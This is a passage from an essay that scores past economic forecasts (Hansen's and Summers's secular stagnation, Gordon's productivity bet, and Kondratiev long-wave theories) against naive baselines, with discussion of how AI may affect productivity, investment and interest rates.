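Hansen's arithmetic supports this. Population grew by about 1.7% a year in the 1950s. Adding 1.5% for output per person gives growth of 3.2%, which, with k at 3, requires investment of 9.6% of output. That is much closer to the old 12% than to the 4.5% for a stationary population. If Hansen had known about the baby boom, he wouldn't have forecast stagnation.

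But this only shows that Hansen's arithmetic was correct. A proper test of the mechanism needs places where population growth was slow. Western Europe's population grew at about half the American rate in the 1950s and 1960s, yet its output per person grew faster and it had very little unemployment. Rebuilding after the war and catching up with American technology gave firms plenty to invest in, and Hansen had listed neither as an outlet for investment. More generally, slower population growth hasn't reliably coincided with weaker economic growth in the industrial countries over the past century.

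Japan supports his argument better. Its working-age population peaked in the 1990s, and its interest rates have been extremely low for most of the time since. But Japanese unemployment was under 3% in the late 2010s. Japan's experience seems to fit the link from population to interest rates reasonably well, but not the further link to a "hard and seemingly immovable core of unemployment".

Summers could make a similar defence. He had recommended that governments raise demand, and during the pandemic they did so on an enormous scale. If stagnation was always conditional on governments not doing this, the inflation of 2022 does not count against the theory. Even so, anyone who bought thirty-year bonds in March 2020 because of the theory made a bad investment.

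Forecasting with a theory also requires forecasting its inputs. Suppose that in 1938 a forecaster gave stagnation an 80% chance if population growth stayed low and a 10% chance if it recovered. The forecast would have been an 80% chance of stagnation if the forecaster was certain that demographers were right to predict low growth, but 45% if the forecaster gave them a 50% chance of being right. Stagnation didn't come, so the first forecast gets a log score of ln(0.20) = −1.61 and the second gets ln(0.55) = −0.60. The theory was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the forecaster trusted the demographers.

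So the defence has some value when the input is easier to predict than the outcome. Summers's labour-force input met that condition, because most people who will be working in twenty years have already been born. Hansen's input depended on how many children people would choose to have, and government borrowing depends on politics. In those cases, a forecaster with the correct mechanism mostly has to guess the input instead of the outcome.

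### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon's version of stagnation is about supply. Inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, changed nearly every part of life, but he thinks the digital revolution changed only one. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, put American productivity growth at 2.36% a year in the eight decades before 1972 and 1.59% afterwards. The internet raised growth to 2.54% between 1996 and 2004, but the rate then fell to 1.33%.

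For the 25 to 40 years after 2007, he expected output per hour to grow by 1.3% a year and hours per head to shrink by 0.4% a year, as baby boomers retired and others left the labour force. Output per head is output per hour multiplied by hours per head, so the growth rates add up to 0.9% a year, compared with an average of 2% over the century before 2007. He expected rising inequality to reduce income growth for the bottom 99% to 0.4%, and higher taxes or lower benefits to reduce it further to 0.2%.

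This forecast is less driven by theory than Gordon's reputation suggests. He assumed that innovation would continue at the pace of the previous four decades, then subtracted for what he called "headwinds", such as stagnating education. His productivity figure almost exactly matches the rate of the nine years before he wrote. Four years earlier, in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (Gordon 2010), he had forecast growth of 1.5% in output per head and 2.05% in private nonfarm productivity for 2007 to 2027. The great inventions were already behind us in 2010, so the change in his forecast by 2014 came mostly from the recent data.

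Robert Gordon's 2014 forecast did well at first. American output per head grew by about 0.9% a year from 2007 to 2019, as he predicted, while a forecast based on the old 2% trend would have been far too high. Since 2019, output per head has grown nearly twice as fast as he predicted, which brings the average since 2007 to roughly 1.2%.

Gordon also argued that people can foresee technology 50 or even 100 years ahead, and gave five historical examples. He then listed and assessed the inventions that optimists were excited about: medical research, small robots, 3-D printing, big data, driverless vehicles and fracking. Of these, big data is the closest to a language model that writes software. His examples show that some people forecast inventions correctly, but a reader in 2014 could not have used them to tell which list of predicted inventions to believe.

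#### The bet

In 2020 Gordon made a public bet with Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has long argued that AI will raise productivity. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's consulting firm, gives the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. The stake is $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

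Gordon is losing the bet. Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. For the ten-year average to finish below 1.8%, growth would have to average less than about 0.8% over the remaining three and a quarter years, which is worse than the slump that made Gordon famous. An undated forecast on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, from only 14 forecasters, gave Brynjolfsson's side a 66% chance, which now looks much too low. Gordon says he is "clearly going to lose", according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*.

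### How much of the rise is AI?

An hour of American work now produces about 5% more than it would have if productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019. But productivity growth in the current cycle is only 0.1 percentage points above the 2.2% average since 1947, so by that standard there is little to explain. Whether the recent growth looks like a boom or a recovery depends on whether one thinks the 2010s were normal or unusually weak.

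The timing makes it hard to credit chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years into a period of less than seven. In March 2025 Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs told Marketplace that AI's effects on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible", and the bank estimated that only about 6% of American companies were using generative AI. Daniel Rock, a colleague of Brynjolfsson's, thinks the AI already showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. That is possible, but the effects of machine learning would be hard to distinguish from those of ordinary software.

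By February 2026, Brynjolfsson was saying that the take-off was finally visible, while Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune 2026). According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson's evidence was that statisticians had cut their count of new jobs by about 403,000 while GDP had grown at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity, but a correction to the payroll count is little evidence of what caused it.

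These revisions are large compared with the effect people are looking for. In an early 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its figure for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mostly by lowering its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, it first reported annualised growth of 3.6%, then revised this to 4.9%. The revised figure is the highest since 2020, and I expect optimists to quote it often, but growth over the full year was a more ordinary 2.4%.

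Building AI, including its data centres, could raise GDP for years before using AI does. Output per hour rises when workers get more capital, even if nobody has learned to do anything better, so RAND warns that a temporary investment surge can give a misleading impression of long-term progress. Total factor productivity, which measures output from a given combination of labour and capital, is the better guide, though it is harder to measure.

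Nobody can put a defensible number on AI's contribution. If the 2010s are the right comparison, AI could account for anything from none to most of the extra 0.8 points a year, and the lower end is easier to defend for the years before 2025. Gordon could therefore lose his bet for reasons other than the one Brynjolfsson gives. Syverson (2026) still treats it as an open question whether AI will bring an acceleration like those that followed earlier general-purpose technologies.

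### AI investment and interest rates

Summers's example of WhatsApp is out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were projected to spend $658 billion on capital investment in 2026, with spending growing by 20% a year until 2030. The 2026 figure is about 2% of American GDP. With k at 3, two-thirds of a percentage point of population growth would require the same amount of investment, although chips wear out much faster than houses and some of the building is abroad. By Hansen's and Summers's reasoning, investment on that scale should raise the neutral rate.

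A second argument goes through saving. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to save, either because they expect to be much richer or because they fear it will kill them. Standard growth theory puts the first part as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 4.5%, the real interest rate rises by 2.5 points. Chow and his colleagues took the low long-term rates of early 2023 as a sign that investors didn't expect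 transformative AI in the next few decades.

Other forces could push the neutral rate down. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, Summers's argument about inequality applies more strongly than it did in 2014. The investment may also not last. Fortune reported a calculation by the strategist Joachim Klement that the big technology companies need $2 trillion to $5 trillion in extra annual revenue to earn even a 10% return. Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, describes a circular arrangement in which Nvidia invests $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends $100 billion on chips. If the spending stops before the revenue arrives, the neutral rate will probably drop again.

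I lean towards expecting higher interest rates while the building continues, but rates alone are a poor signal of AI progress because government deficits can raise them just as easily.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen: weak recoveries and lasting mass unemployment | Miss | "No change" from 1938 also misses, but a return to earlier growth rates does well |
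| Hansen: about 5 million more Americans in the 1940s | Miss | Repeating the 1930s misses by less |
| Hansen: foreign investment matters far less for fifty years | Partial | Partial |
| Reconversion office: perhaps 8 million unemployed by spring 1946 | Miss | "No change" from wartime comes much closer |
| Summers: low rates, low inflation and weak growth until 2035 | Partial, with the hits before 2021 | The same |
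| Gordon (2010): productivity growth of 2.05% a year, 2007–2027 | Almost certain miss, too high | Repeating 2004–2013 misses on the low side |
| Gordon (2014): output per head up 0.9% a year for 25–40 years after 2007 | Not yet due; accurate to 2019 and too low since | The 2% trend is further off so far |
| Gordon: productivity growth of 1.8% or less in the 2020s | Probable miss | The 2010s rate misses, and the average since 1947 probably hits |

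## Long waves

In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratiev ran an institute in Moscow that studied the ups and downs of capitalist economies. He gathered British, French and American figures on prices, interest rates, wages, trade and output, starting around 1790, and dated two and a half waves in them:

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upswing begins | 1787–93 | 1844–51 | 1890–96 |
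| Downswing begins | 1810–17 | 1870–75 | 1914–20 |

Kondratiev could see the wave fairly easily in prices. Coal output and foreign trade had grown so much that any wave in them was hard to spot, so he fitted a long-run growth curve to each series, subtracted it, and averaged the remainder over nine years at a time. In *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, Hecht traces the statistical case for long waves to eight English and five French series that Kondratiev treated this way. Joshua Goldstein, an American political scientist who later made long-wave forecasts of his own, reports in *The Long Wave Debate 3* that Kondratiev found the wave in only 11 of 21 series on production and consumption.

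### What might drive the wave

Kondratiev attributed long waves to investment in railways, canals, factories and other costly equipment that lasts for decades. When firms build a lot of it at once, capital becomes scarce and expensive, and building slows. Savings then pile up, borrowing gets cheaper, old equipment wears out, and another round of building begins.

Leon Trotsky accepted that capitalism had long periods of fast and slow growth, but denied that they formed a cycle. According to Goldstein's *The Long Wave Debate 1*, Trotsky argued that new colonies, new resources, wars and revolutions determined how long each period lasted. If upswings depend on events like these, nobody can forecast when the next one will begin.

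The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that innovations come in clusters and create a fast-growing leading sector. While that sector is profitable, firms have little reason to try anything radical. When returns shrink, growth slows and firms look for something new. Gerhard Mensch argued in the 1970s that depressions trigger "basic" innovations, which create new industries. Christopher Freeman thought these innovations spread mainly in the recovery, once demand was growing again.

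Ernest Mandel, the Belgian Marxist who thought full automation was impossible under capitalism, argued that a falling rate of profit ended each upswing, but that recovery needed a push from outside, such as imperial expansion or the defeat of a labour movement. His theory could therefore in principle predict when a boom would end, but not when a slump would.

Goldstein argues that war drives long waves. Growth fills the treasuries of the great powers, which fight bigger wars ten to fifteen years later. These wars raise prices, lower real wages and drain the economy, and growth resumes only after a long peace.

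Carlota Perez's account, which builds on Schumpeter and Freeman, starts with a technological revolution. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez 2012) explains why deployment comes so long after installation. Successful firms resist the new way of working, so it takes loosely regulated finance to force the technology through. This makes some people and regions rich, leaves others behind, and ends in a crash. Public anger then pushes governments to restrain finance and widen markets, which begins the deployment period, or golden age.

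These theories aren't strictly incompatible, and Goldstein's own model includes innovation and investment as well as war. But in *Knowledge Cumulation in the Long Cycle Field* he complains that the schools largely talk past each other, because each has its own list of problems and its own literature.

### Why the wave is hard to test

There has been time for fewer than five complete fifty-year waves since 1790. Van Ewijk, who searched for them in 1982, thought that only another century or two of data would solve the problem of having so few.

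Smoothing the data makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for long waves. A nine-year moving average completely removes a nine-year business cycle but keeps about 95% of the height of a fifty-year swing. Neighbouring averages also share eight of their nine years, so their correlation is about 0.89 even when the yearly figures are pure noise. The smoothed line then rises and falls in long curves that can be mistaken for real cycles. Eugen Slutsky, a contemporary of Kondratiev, showed how averaging random numbers can produce cycles.

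The waves also depend on the choice of growth curve. Kondratiev used a straight line for some series and equations with squared or cubed terms for others, without saying what the curves were supposed to represent. Oparin, a critic, added a few years of data to some of the series and fitted new curves, and the waves that remained had different dates and heights.

Goldstein collected the dates that 33 scholars had given for long waves and found them remarkably close. This agreement is limited evidence for the waves, since the dates come largely from prices, which all the scholars could see. After the Second World War, prices and output moved differently, and the scholars' dates diverged. Walt Rostow, who used prices, put a peak in 1951 and a trough in 1972. Mandel, who used output, put the peak in the late 1960s. In 1975, the economy was therefore early in an upswing by Rostow's dating and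 early in a downswing by Mandel's.

### Does output move in waves?

The usual evidence for waves in output compares growth rates between upswings and downswings. In Mandel's figures, world trade grew by 5.5% a year from 1840 to 1870, 2.2% from 1870 to 1890, 3.7% from 1891 to 1913, 0.4% from 1914 to 1937 and 4.8% from 1938 to 1967. But Mandel chose separate turning points for each series from its own peaks and troughs, and growth measured from a trough to a peak will nearly always be faster than growth from a peak to a trough.

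Van der Zwan took his dates from prices instead, and reached the opposite conclusion about the United States:

| Growth per year | Upswing to 1873 | Downswing to about 1894 | Upswing to 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, industrial output | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Van der Zwan, manufacturing | 6.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

The second upswing is the fastest of the three periods in Mandel's figures but the slowest in Van der Zwan's. In both sets of figures, the periods differ by about a percentage point or less, so a small change in dates or data can change the result. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht, who were sympathetic to the theory, fixed the dates in advance and applied them to eleven national series. They found waves only from about 1890 onward, a span of less than two full cycles, and none in Britain.

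Other researchers have used spectral analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. Van Ewijk found a cycle of fifty to sixty years in British, French, German and American prices between 1770 and 1930, but the cycle disappeared when he extended the data to 1977. He found no such cycle in output, investment or trade. Kuczynski, using world data for 1850 to 1976, found a sixty-year cycle in production and trade. It accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of the variation around the trend, and he admitted that it could be random.

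*Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* applies a more flexible method to prices and world GDP, and cites the results' agreement with the existing chronology as one reason to consider the method reliable. But scholars built much of that chronology from price data, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

Goldstein's test is more interesting because it doesn't assume a cycle. In his 1989 conference paper, *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave*, he took annual figures up to 1935 for deaths in great-power wars, world industrial production, British prices and English real wages. He then estimated how far each depended on the previous twelve years of all four. Growth in production led to more severe war, and war lowered later production and raised prices. When he used only the previous five years, the link from production to war disappeared, as his theory predicted.

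These results support his mechanism, but each equation's 48 coefficients (four variables times twelve years) were estimated from about 170 years of data, which included only three of the wars he classed as major. He also left out the Second World War, which came at the wrong point in the wave. He attributed its timing to the sudden arrival of American wealth in Europe's conflicts, and conceded that the pattern might have ended for good in the twentieth century.

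There is decent evidence for long swings in prices before the 1930s, and big wars explain much of these swings. The evidence for waves in output is weak, and output is what matters for a forecast of technology.

### Do basic innovations cluster?

Mensch counted basic innovations by decade and found clusters in 1815–27, 1871–85 and 1926–38, with few in the long periods between. Deciding what to count is difficult. The economist Edwin Mansfield pointed out that Mensch's list included the zipper but not the electronic computer or the birth control pill, and that it dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, although 1913 was at least as good a date. Freeman and two colleagues re-dated the same set of innovations and found no general support for the claim that they cluster in depressions. Some did cluster in the 1930s, but mostly during the recovery.

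Kleinknecht used a list of 120 innovations that another researcher had drawn up for a different purpose, which reduces the risk of bias. New products did cluster in the downswings, while improvements to existing processes clustered in the upswings. This is probably the best evidence for Mensch's view.

A simple calculation shows how little some of these clusters amount to. Van Duijn, another long-wave economist, listed 40 major innovations between 1921 and 1957:

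| Phase | Innovations | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, 1921–29 | 5 | 9.7 |
| Depression, 1930–37 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Recovery, 1938–48 | 15 | 11.9 |
| Prosperity, 1949–57 | 9 | 9.7 |

If innovations arrived at random at a constant rate, differences at least this large would turn up about 28% of the time (a chi-squared test gives 3.8 with three degrees of freedom). But Kuczynski's list has about 1.5 basic innovations a year from 1878 to 1899 and only 0.13 a year from 1899 to 1922. That gap can't plausibly be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that he chose the dates after seeing the data. However, there is reason to doubt the list, because it has only about three basic innovations for the later period, when the aeroplane, the assembly line, synthetic fertiliser and the vacuum tube appeared.

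In 2003 Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen combined several earlier lists of innovations and compared the yearly counts with what a random process would produce. The counts varied somewhat more than chance would allow, but the data supported none of the stronger claims about clustering that a long wave would require. Innovations may well cluster a little, since one often leads to another, but that doesn't mean the clusters come every fifty years.

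### Mandel, Mensch and Perez

Mandel made the best forecast of the three. In 1964, during the postwar boom, he described it as a long upswing that had begun in 1940 and would run until 1965 or 1970. By his later figures, average annual industrial growth between 1947–66 and 1967–75 fell from 5.0% to 1.9% in the United States, from 8.9% to 4.6% in the six original members of the European Economic Community, and from 9.6% to 7.9% in Japan. Most economists date the slowdown to 1973, so he was a few years early, but anyone who extended the growth rates of the early 1960s was badly wrong.

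Mandel's mechanism also did fairly well. Profit rates peaked in the United States in 1965, in Britain in 1966, and in France, West Germany and Japan in 1969. A forecaster without a theory could have guessed that such unusual growth would eventually return to its old average, but would have had no reason to say when. But Mandel's 1985 forecast of a long continuing depression did much worse. His theory did not cover recoveries, which might have given him reason to doubt that forecast.

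Mensch predicted in 1975 that the next burst of basic innovations would come around 1989. The three earlier bursts he identified were centered on 1821, 1878 and 1932, about 55 years apart on average. Adding 55 years to 1932 gives 1987, so his theory of depressions contributed very little to the date.

Whether his predicted burst of innovation around 1989 happened depends on which innovations one counts, and nobody agreed on a list beforehand. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989, and digital mobile phone networks and lithium-ion batteries both reached the market in 1991. But the microprocessor (1971) and the personal computer came before any reasonable window around 1989, and the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and large language models came after it.

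The date of Perez's forecast golden age has kept moving later. Her 2002 book appeared in the slump after the dotcom crash, when many investors had given up on the internet, and she argued that it was in the middle of a normal transition. She was right about the internet, although extrapolating the growth in the number of users would have worked as well. In 2012 she thought the world was at the turning point, which her chart dated "2007–???". *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, in strategy+business, used her theory to suggest that the malaise that began in 2007 might be about to end. *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (Perez 2021) still put the golden age in the future. In a 2022 essay listed in *Articles and Blogs*, she blames the length of the installation period chiefly on China and a financial system cut off from production.

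Perez sets no deadline for the golden age, but one can be inferred from her dates for past turning points. On her chart, the earlier ones lasted between two years (1848–50) and fourteen (the United States, 1929–43). The present one started in 2007 and has lasted nineteen years. If fourteen years is the limit, the golden age should have begun by 2021. *Research Project*, a page on her website about her next book, concedes that the process "has lasted much longer" this time and treats the reason as an open question.

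Perez always made the golden age conditional. Her 2002 book, in a passage quoted by Stratechery, says it depends on "the institutional and social choices made". The condition is sensible, but it means that governments can always be blamed if the golden age doesn't arrive. Even people who accept her theory disagree about which stage we are in. According to Wladawsky-Berger, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, broke with Perez because he thought the move to deployment had already happened. If two people who accept the same theory can disagree by twenty years about the current stage, the theory isn't much help in forecasting.

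### Goldstein's first forecast

Goldstein deserves a closer look because he gave dates, named his variables, and came back fifteen years later to mark his own work. His scheme runs like a clock that starts at a peak in inflation. The last such peak was in 1980, and he later suggested 2030 for the next one:

| Event | Years after the price peak | Counting from 1980 | Counting from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
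| Growth starts to pick up | 12 | 1992 | 2042 |
| Investment starts to pick up | 15 | 1995 | 2045 |
| Innovation peaks | 19 | 1999 | 2049 |
| Military spending starts to rise | 21 | 2001 | 2051 |
| Inflation starts to rise | 25 | 2005 | 2055 |

In the late 1980s he used this scheme to project a "rebirth" phase of faster growth, low inflation and falling military spending. That went against the mood of the time, as Ronald Reagan had sharply increased defence spending and inflation had climbed from 1.8% in 1986 to 4.5% in 1989. Barron's interviewed him about the "Nifty '90s" in 1988.

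Goldstein's *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004* checks the forecast against three American series. Military spending fell from over 5% of GDP in 1989 to about 3% in 2000, and inflation averaged just under 3% a year in the 1990s. The forecast was right about both, while a forecast of no change from 1989 would have been wrong about military spending and too high on inflation. The 1988 version of the military forecast is especially impressive, but by the time of the 1989 paper the build-up had stopped and Soviet policy had visibly changed.

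The evidence on growth is less clear. In the summary of his 2004 paper, Goldstein claims "strong predictive power" and counts higher production growth among the successes. Later in the paper, he admits that growth in GDP per head shows no obvious slowdown and speed-up. It fluctuated widely before 1992 and then held steady at around 3% a year until 2001, and he is unsure how to interpret this.

His admission is mostly right. On current figures, American GDP per head grew by about 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1991 and 2.5% from 1991 to 2000. Growth did accelerate somewhat, but the second figure falls to 2.2% if the period runs to 2004. The steadiness doesn't fit his timing either, since economists who study it usually date it from about 1984, in the middle of what he called the "stagnation" phase.

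The bigger problem is that his theory concerns the leading industrial countries as a group, yet he used American data. He acknowledged choosing it because it was easy to get, but among the big economies it was also the most favourable to his theory. Japanese growth collapsed in the 1990s and western Europe's didn't improve.

Two smaller differences also make the original text worth checking. The 1989 paper dated the rebirth phase "?1995–2010?", and someone who relied on those dates would have expected peace and prosperity through the Iraq war and the financial crisis. The 2004 paper moves the start to 1992 and tentatively ends the phase in 2001. The 2004 paper also says that "real wages fall" in the stagnation phase, where the original had "real wages recover". The change may be a slip, but it makes the forecast look better because American wages were weak in the 1980s.

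### Goldstein's second forecast

Goldstein's 2004 paper also included a forecast, though he said he had no particular reason to expect the timing to hold. If it did, strong growth would continue until about 2015 and inflation would begin to rise. A dangerous phase would follow from 2015 to 2030, with war most likely in the late 2020s and prices peaking around 2030. He feared that conditions in the 1990s might be the best anyone would see for decades.

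The first part of the forecast failed. The 2008 financial crisis brought the deepest American recession since the Second World War. In what should have been an expansion, GDP per head grew by only about 0.9% a year from 2004 to 2015, less than half the rate of the 1990s. Inflation didn't build up either. It averaged about 1.8% a year in the 2010s, lower than in the supposedly low-inflation 1990s, and central banks spent much of the decade trying to raise it.

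In the 2020s, events began to match his forecast much more closely. American inflation surged, and in February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, starting the largest war in Europe since 1945. World military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024. Someone who remembered in 2022 having read the paper in 2004 could reasonably have been impressed.

How impressive it is to forecast a burst of inflation depends on how often one happens anyway. The years 1946 to 2025 contain 66 periods of fifteen consecutive years, and in 46 of them American consumer prices rose by more than 5% in at least one year. So a forecaster with no theory could have given a burst of inflation between 2015 and 2030 a 70% chance. If a follower of Goldstein had said 90%, the gain in log score would have been only ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25.

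Goldstein also got the cause largely wrong. In his model, inflation comes from war and from a long expansion running into its limits. The inflation of 2021 came first from the pandemic, which disrupted supply while governments supported demand. The war in Ukraine then added to it by raising energy and food prices. Inflation had fallen to around 3% by 2024, but it could rise again before 2030, and a peak above that of 2022 would count in his favour.

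His forecast about war is harder to judge. Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't count as a great-power war under the definition behind his historical data, because Ukraine isn't a great power. He switched to American military spending as a share of GDP because nuclear weapons had made the old measure obsolete. By that measure, the upswing began on time in 2001. Spending reached nearly 5% of GDP in 2010 but was back to about 3% by 2024. The upswing should have lasted until the late 2020s, but it had disappeared by the middle of the period. He may still turn out to be right about the danger of war, and the poor record of the rest of the scheme isn't a reason to dismiss that worry.

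Goldstein's predictions about innovation matter most for AI but get the least attention. In 1989 he defined the phase before a price peak as one in which investment stagnates and "innovation is low". His later dates place that phase from 2015 to 2030. During that period, however, AI has gone from recognising images to proving famous conjectures, and technology companies have started one of the largest investment booms on record. If his timing is right, innovation will next peak in 2049.

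### The sixth wave

Many long-wave writers number the waves from the Industrial Revolution and count computing as the fifth. They have made plenty of forecasts about which technologies will lead the sixth:

| Forecast | Lead technologies | Did it name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez, 2012 | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, new materials | No |
| Grinin and Grinin, 2014 | Medicine first, with bio-, nano-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies | Not as the leader |
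| Bergman, 2018 | "Bits, Atoms, Neurons, and Genes" | Not in its headings |
| World Economic Forum, 2021 | AI, connected devices, robotics, drones | Yes |

*The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution* (Grinin and Grinin, 2014) and a later version, *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev), predict that ageing populations will create a huge demand for medicine, which will drive progress in the other fields. They place the breakthrough in the 2030s and 2040s, so it is too early to score the forecast. Bergman's list comes from a 2018 book described in Quillette's *Old Model New Tricks* (2023). "Neurons" in that list means technologies that draw on neuroscience.

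The World Economic Forum's *Waves of change* (2021) put AI first, but by then a program had beaten the world's best Go players, language models could write passable essays, and AI was in the news every week. The earlier lists mostly contain whatever research funders were excited about at the time, and nanotechnology has been on them for at least twenty years. Goldstein's 1989 list for the previous wave was similar: biotechnology, electronics, telecommunications and space. Electronics and telecommunications did lead the 1990s, but both were already growing fast when he wrote.

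This is unsurprising, because the theory of long waves doesn't link dates in the cycle to particular technologies. A writer who knows that a sixth wave is due still has to guess which technologies it will involve, using the same means as everyone else.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mandel (1964): the boom ends around 1965–70 | Hit, a few years early | "The same growth rate" misses |
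| Mensch (1975): a burst of basic innovations around 1989 | Unscorable without an agreed list | Adding 55 years to the last burst gives nearly the same date |
| Perez: a golden age follows the 2007–08 crash | Unscorable as written; a miss if her earlier turning points set the deadline | "No change" hits |
| Goldstein (1989): faster growth in the 1990s | Partial | "The same growth rate" is a little low for the United States |
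| Goldstein (1989): low inflation in the 1990s | Hit | The 1989 rate is too high |
| Goldstein (1989): falling military spending | Hit | "No change" misses |
| Goldstein (2004): strong growth to about 2015 | Miss | The 1990s rate also misses |
| Goldstein (2004): inflation trends upward from about 2005 | Miss | "No change" does well until 2021 |
| Goldstein (2004): danger of war from 2015, price peak around 2030 | Not yet due; partial so far | A burst of inflation was 70% likely anyway |
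| Sixth-wave lists from before 2020: the lead technologies | Not yet due, but none put AI first | Extending the growth of computing comes closer |

Long-wave writers made three clearly correct forecasts, a better record than that of Marx's or Hansen's followers. But all three were about growth, prices or military budgets, and long-wave writers were no better than anyone else at predicting which technology would arrive or when.

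### A new wave or the end of the last one?

Long-wave writers disagree about whether AI starts a sixth wave or belongs to the fifth. *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) examines this question. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) places AI firmly in the fifth wave, as the third stage of the computer revolution, after the microprocessor and the internet. She calls AI a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution, and compares it to plastics, which reached every industry in the middle of the age of mass production without starting a new age.

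Perez also expects a crash before any golden age. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she told the Financial Times, in a column that The Irish Times republished as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). The column places AI in the "manic installation phase", which is odd because her 2012 chart ended that phase in 2007. In *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, Labia (2026) sees the same late-stage signs in record borrowing, circular earnings and soaring valuations.

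A crash is quite likely, but the evidence for one doesn't depend on long-wave theory. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust. They also find that, unlike in past busts, customers have so far kept up with construction. They estimate that AI infrastructure brings in 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

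A crash also wouldn't show which wave AI belongs to, since some of the technologies in that sample founded new industries and others were ordinary products like bicycles. Perez's main argument, that AI depends on the internet and powerful chips, doesn't settle the question either, because computers depended on electricity and she still counts them as a separate revolution. She accepts that some technologies, such as steel and early computers, were part of one revolution and forerunners of the next, and that AI could be another such forerunner.

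The timing of past waves doesn't help to forecast AI, because the theories disagree about when the next wave is due. Perez's five revolutions began in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, an average of fifty years apart. At that interval a sixth would have begun in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, which fits the view Perez rejects, that AI is a new revolution. Mensch's interval puts the next burst of innovation in about 2044, and Goldstein's timing puts it in 2049.

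Her definition of a technological revolution is more useful. It requires a cluster of connected innovations, usually with a cheap new input, new industries and a new infrastructure. If AI is a late stage of computing, most of its revenue in 2035 should still come from software and cloud services, and the big companies of the internet era should still collect most of the profit. If it is a new wave, by then there should be large industries that barely exist today, perhaps in robots or in materials and medicines that AI designs, and firms in other sectors should have reorganised around it. The Irish Times complicates this distinction by suggesting that today's AI companies might move into healthcare or cars themselves, in which case existing companies would own the new industries.

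The timing of the benefits would also differ. On the late-stage reading, a crash and sensible policy could bring broad gains by the early 2030s. If a new wave began in 2022 and installation takes its usual two or three decades, most people would not benefit until between 2042 and 2052.

Both readings assume that AI will be about as large and as slow as railways, cars or computers, because the theory is based only on such cases. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns that people who turn to history when uncertain tend to find a reassuring story. A system that can do most of the research behind the next technology might shorten the waves from fifty years to ten, or make the idea of separate waves useless. Long-wave theory offers no way to estimate the chance of that, and a forecaster who adopts it in effect assumes the chance is close to zero.

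## The end of work

Long-wave writers assume that people who lose their jobs to one technology will find new ones in the industries the next technology creates. Writers who predict the end of work think this will eventually stop. They argue that machines will keep getting better and taking over tasks people are paid to do, until there is little left for people to do.

That argument leaves out what happens after a machine takes over a task. Suppose a factory employs 100 people, and new machines halve the labour it needs for each unit. If sales stay the same, 50 people lose their jobs. But the product now costs less to make, and if competition cuts the price by 30%, customers will buy more. The factory will still need all 100 people if sales double, which requires sales to rise by about 1.9% for every 1% fall in price.

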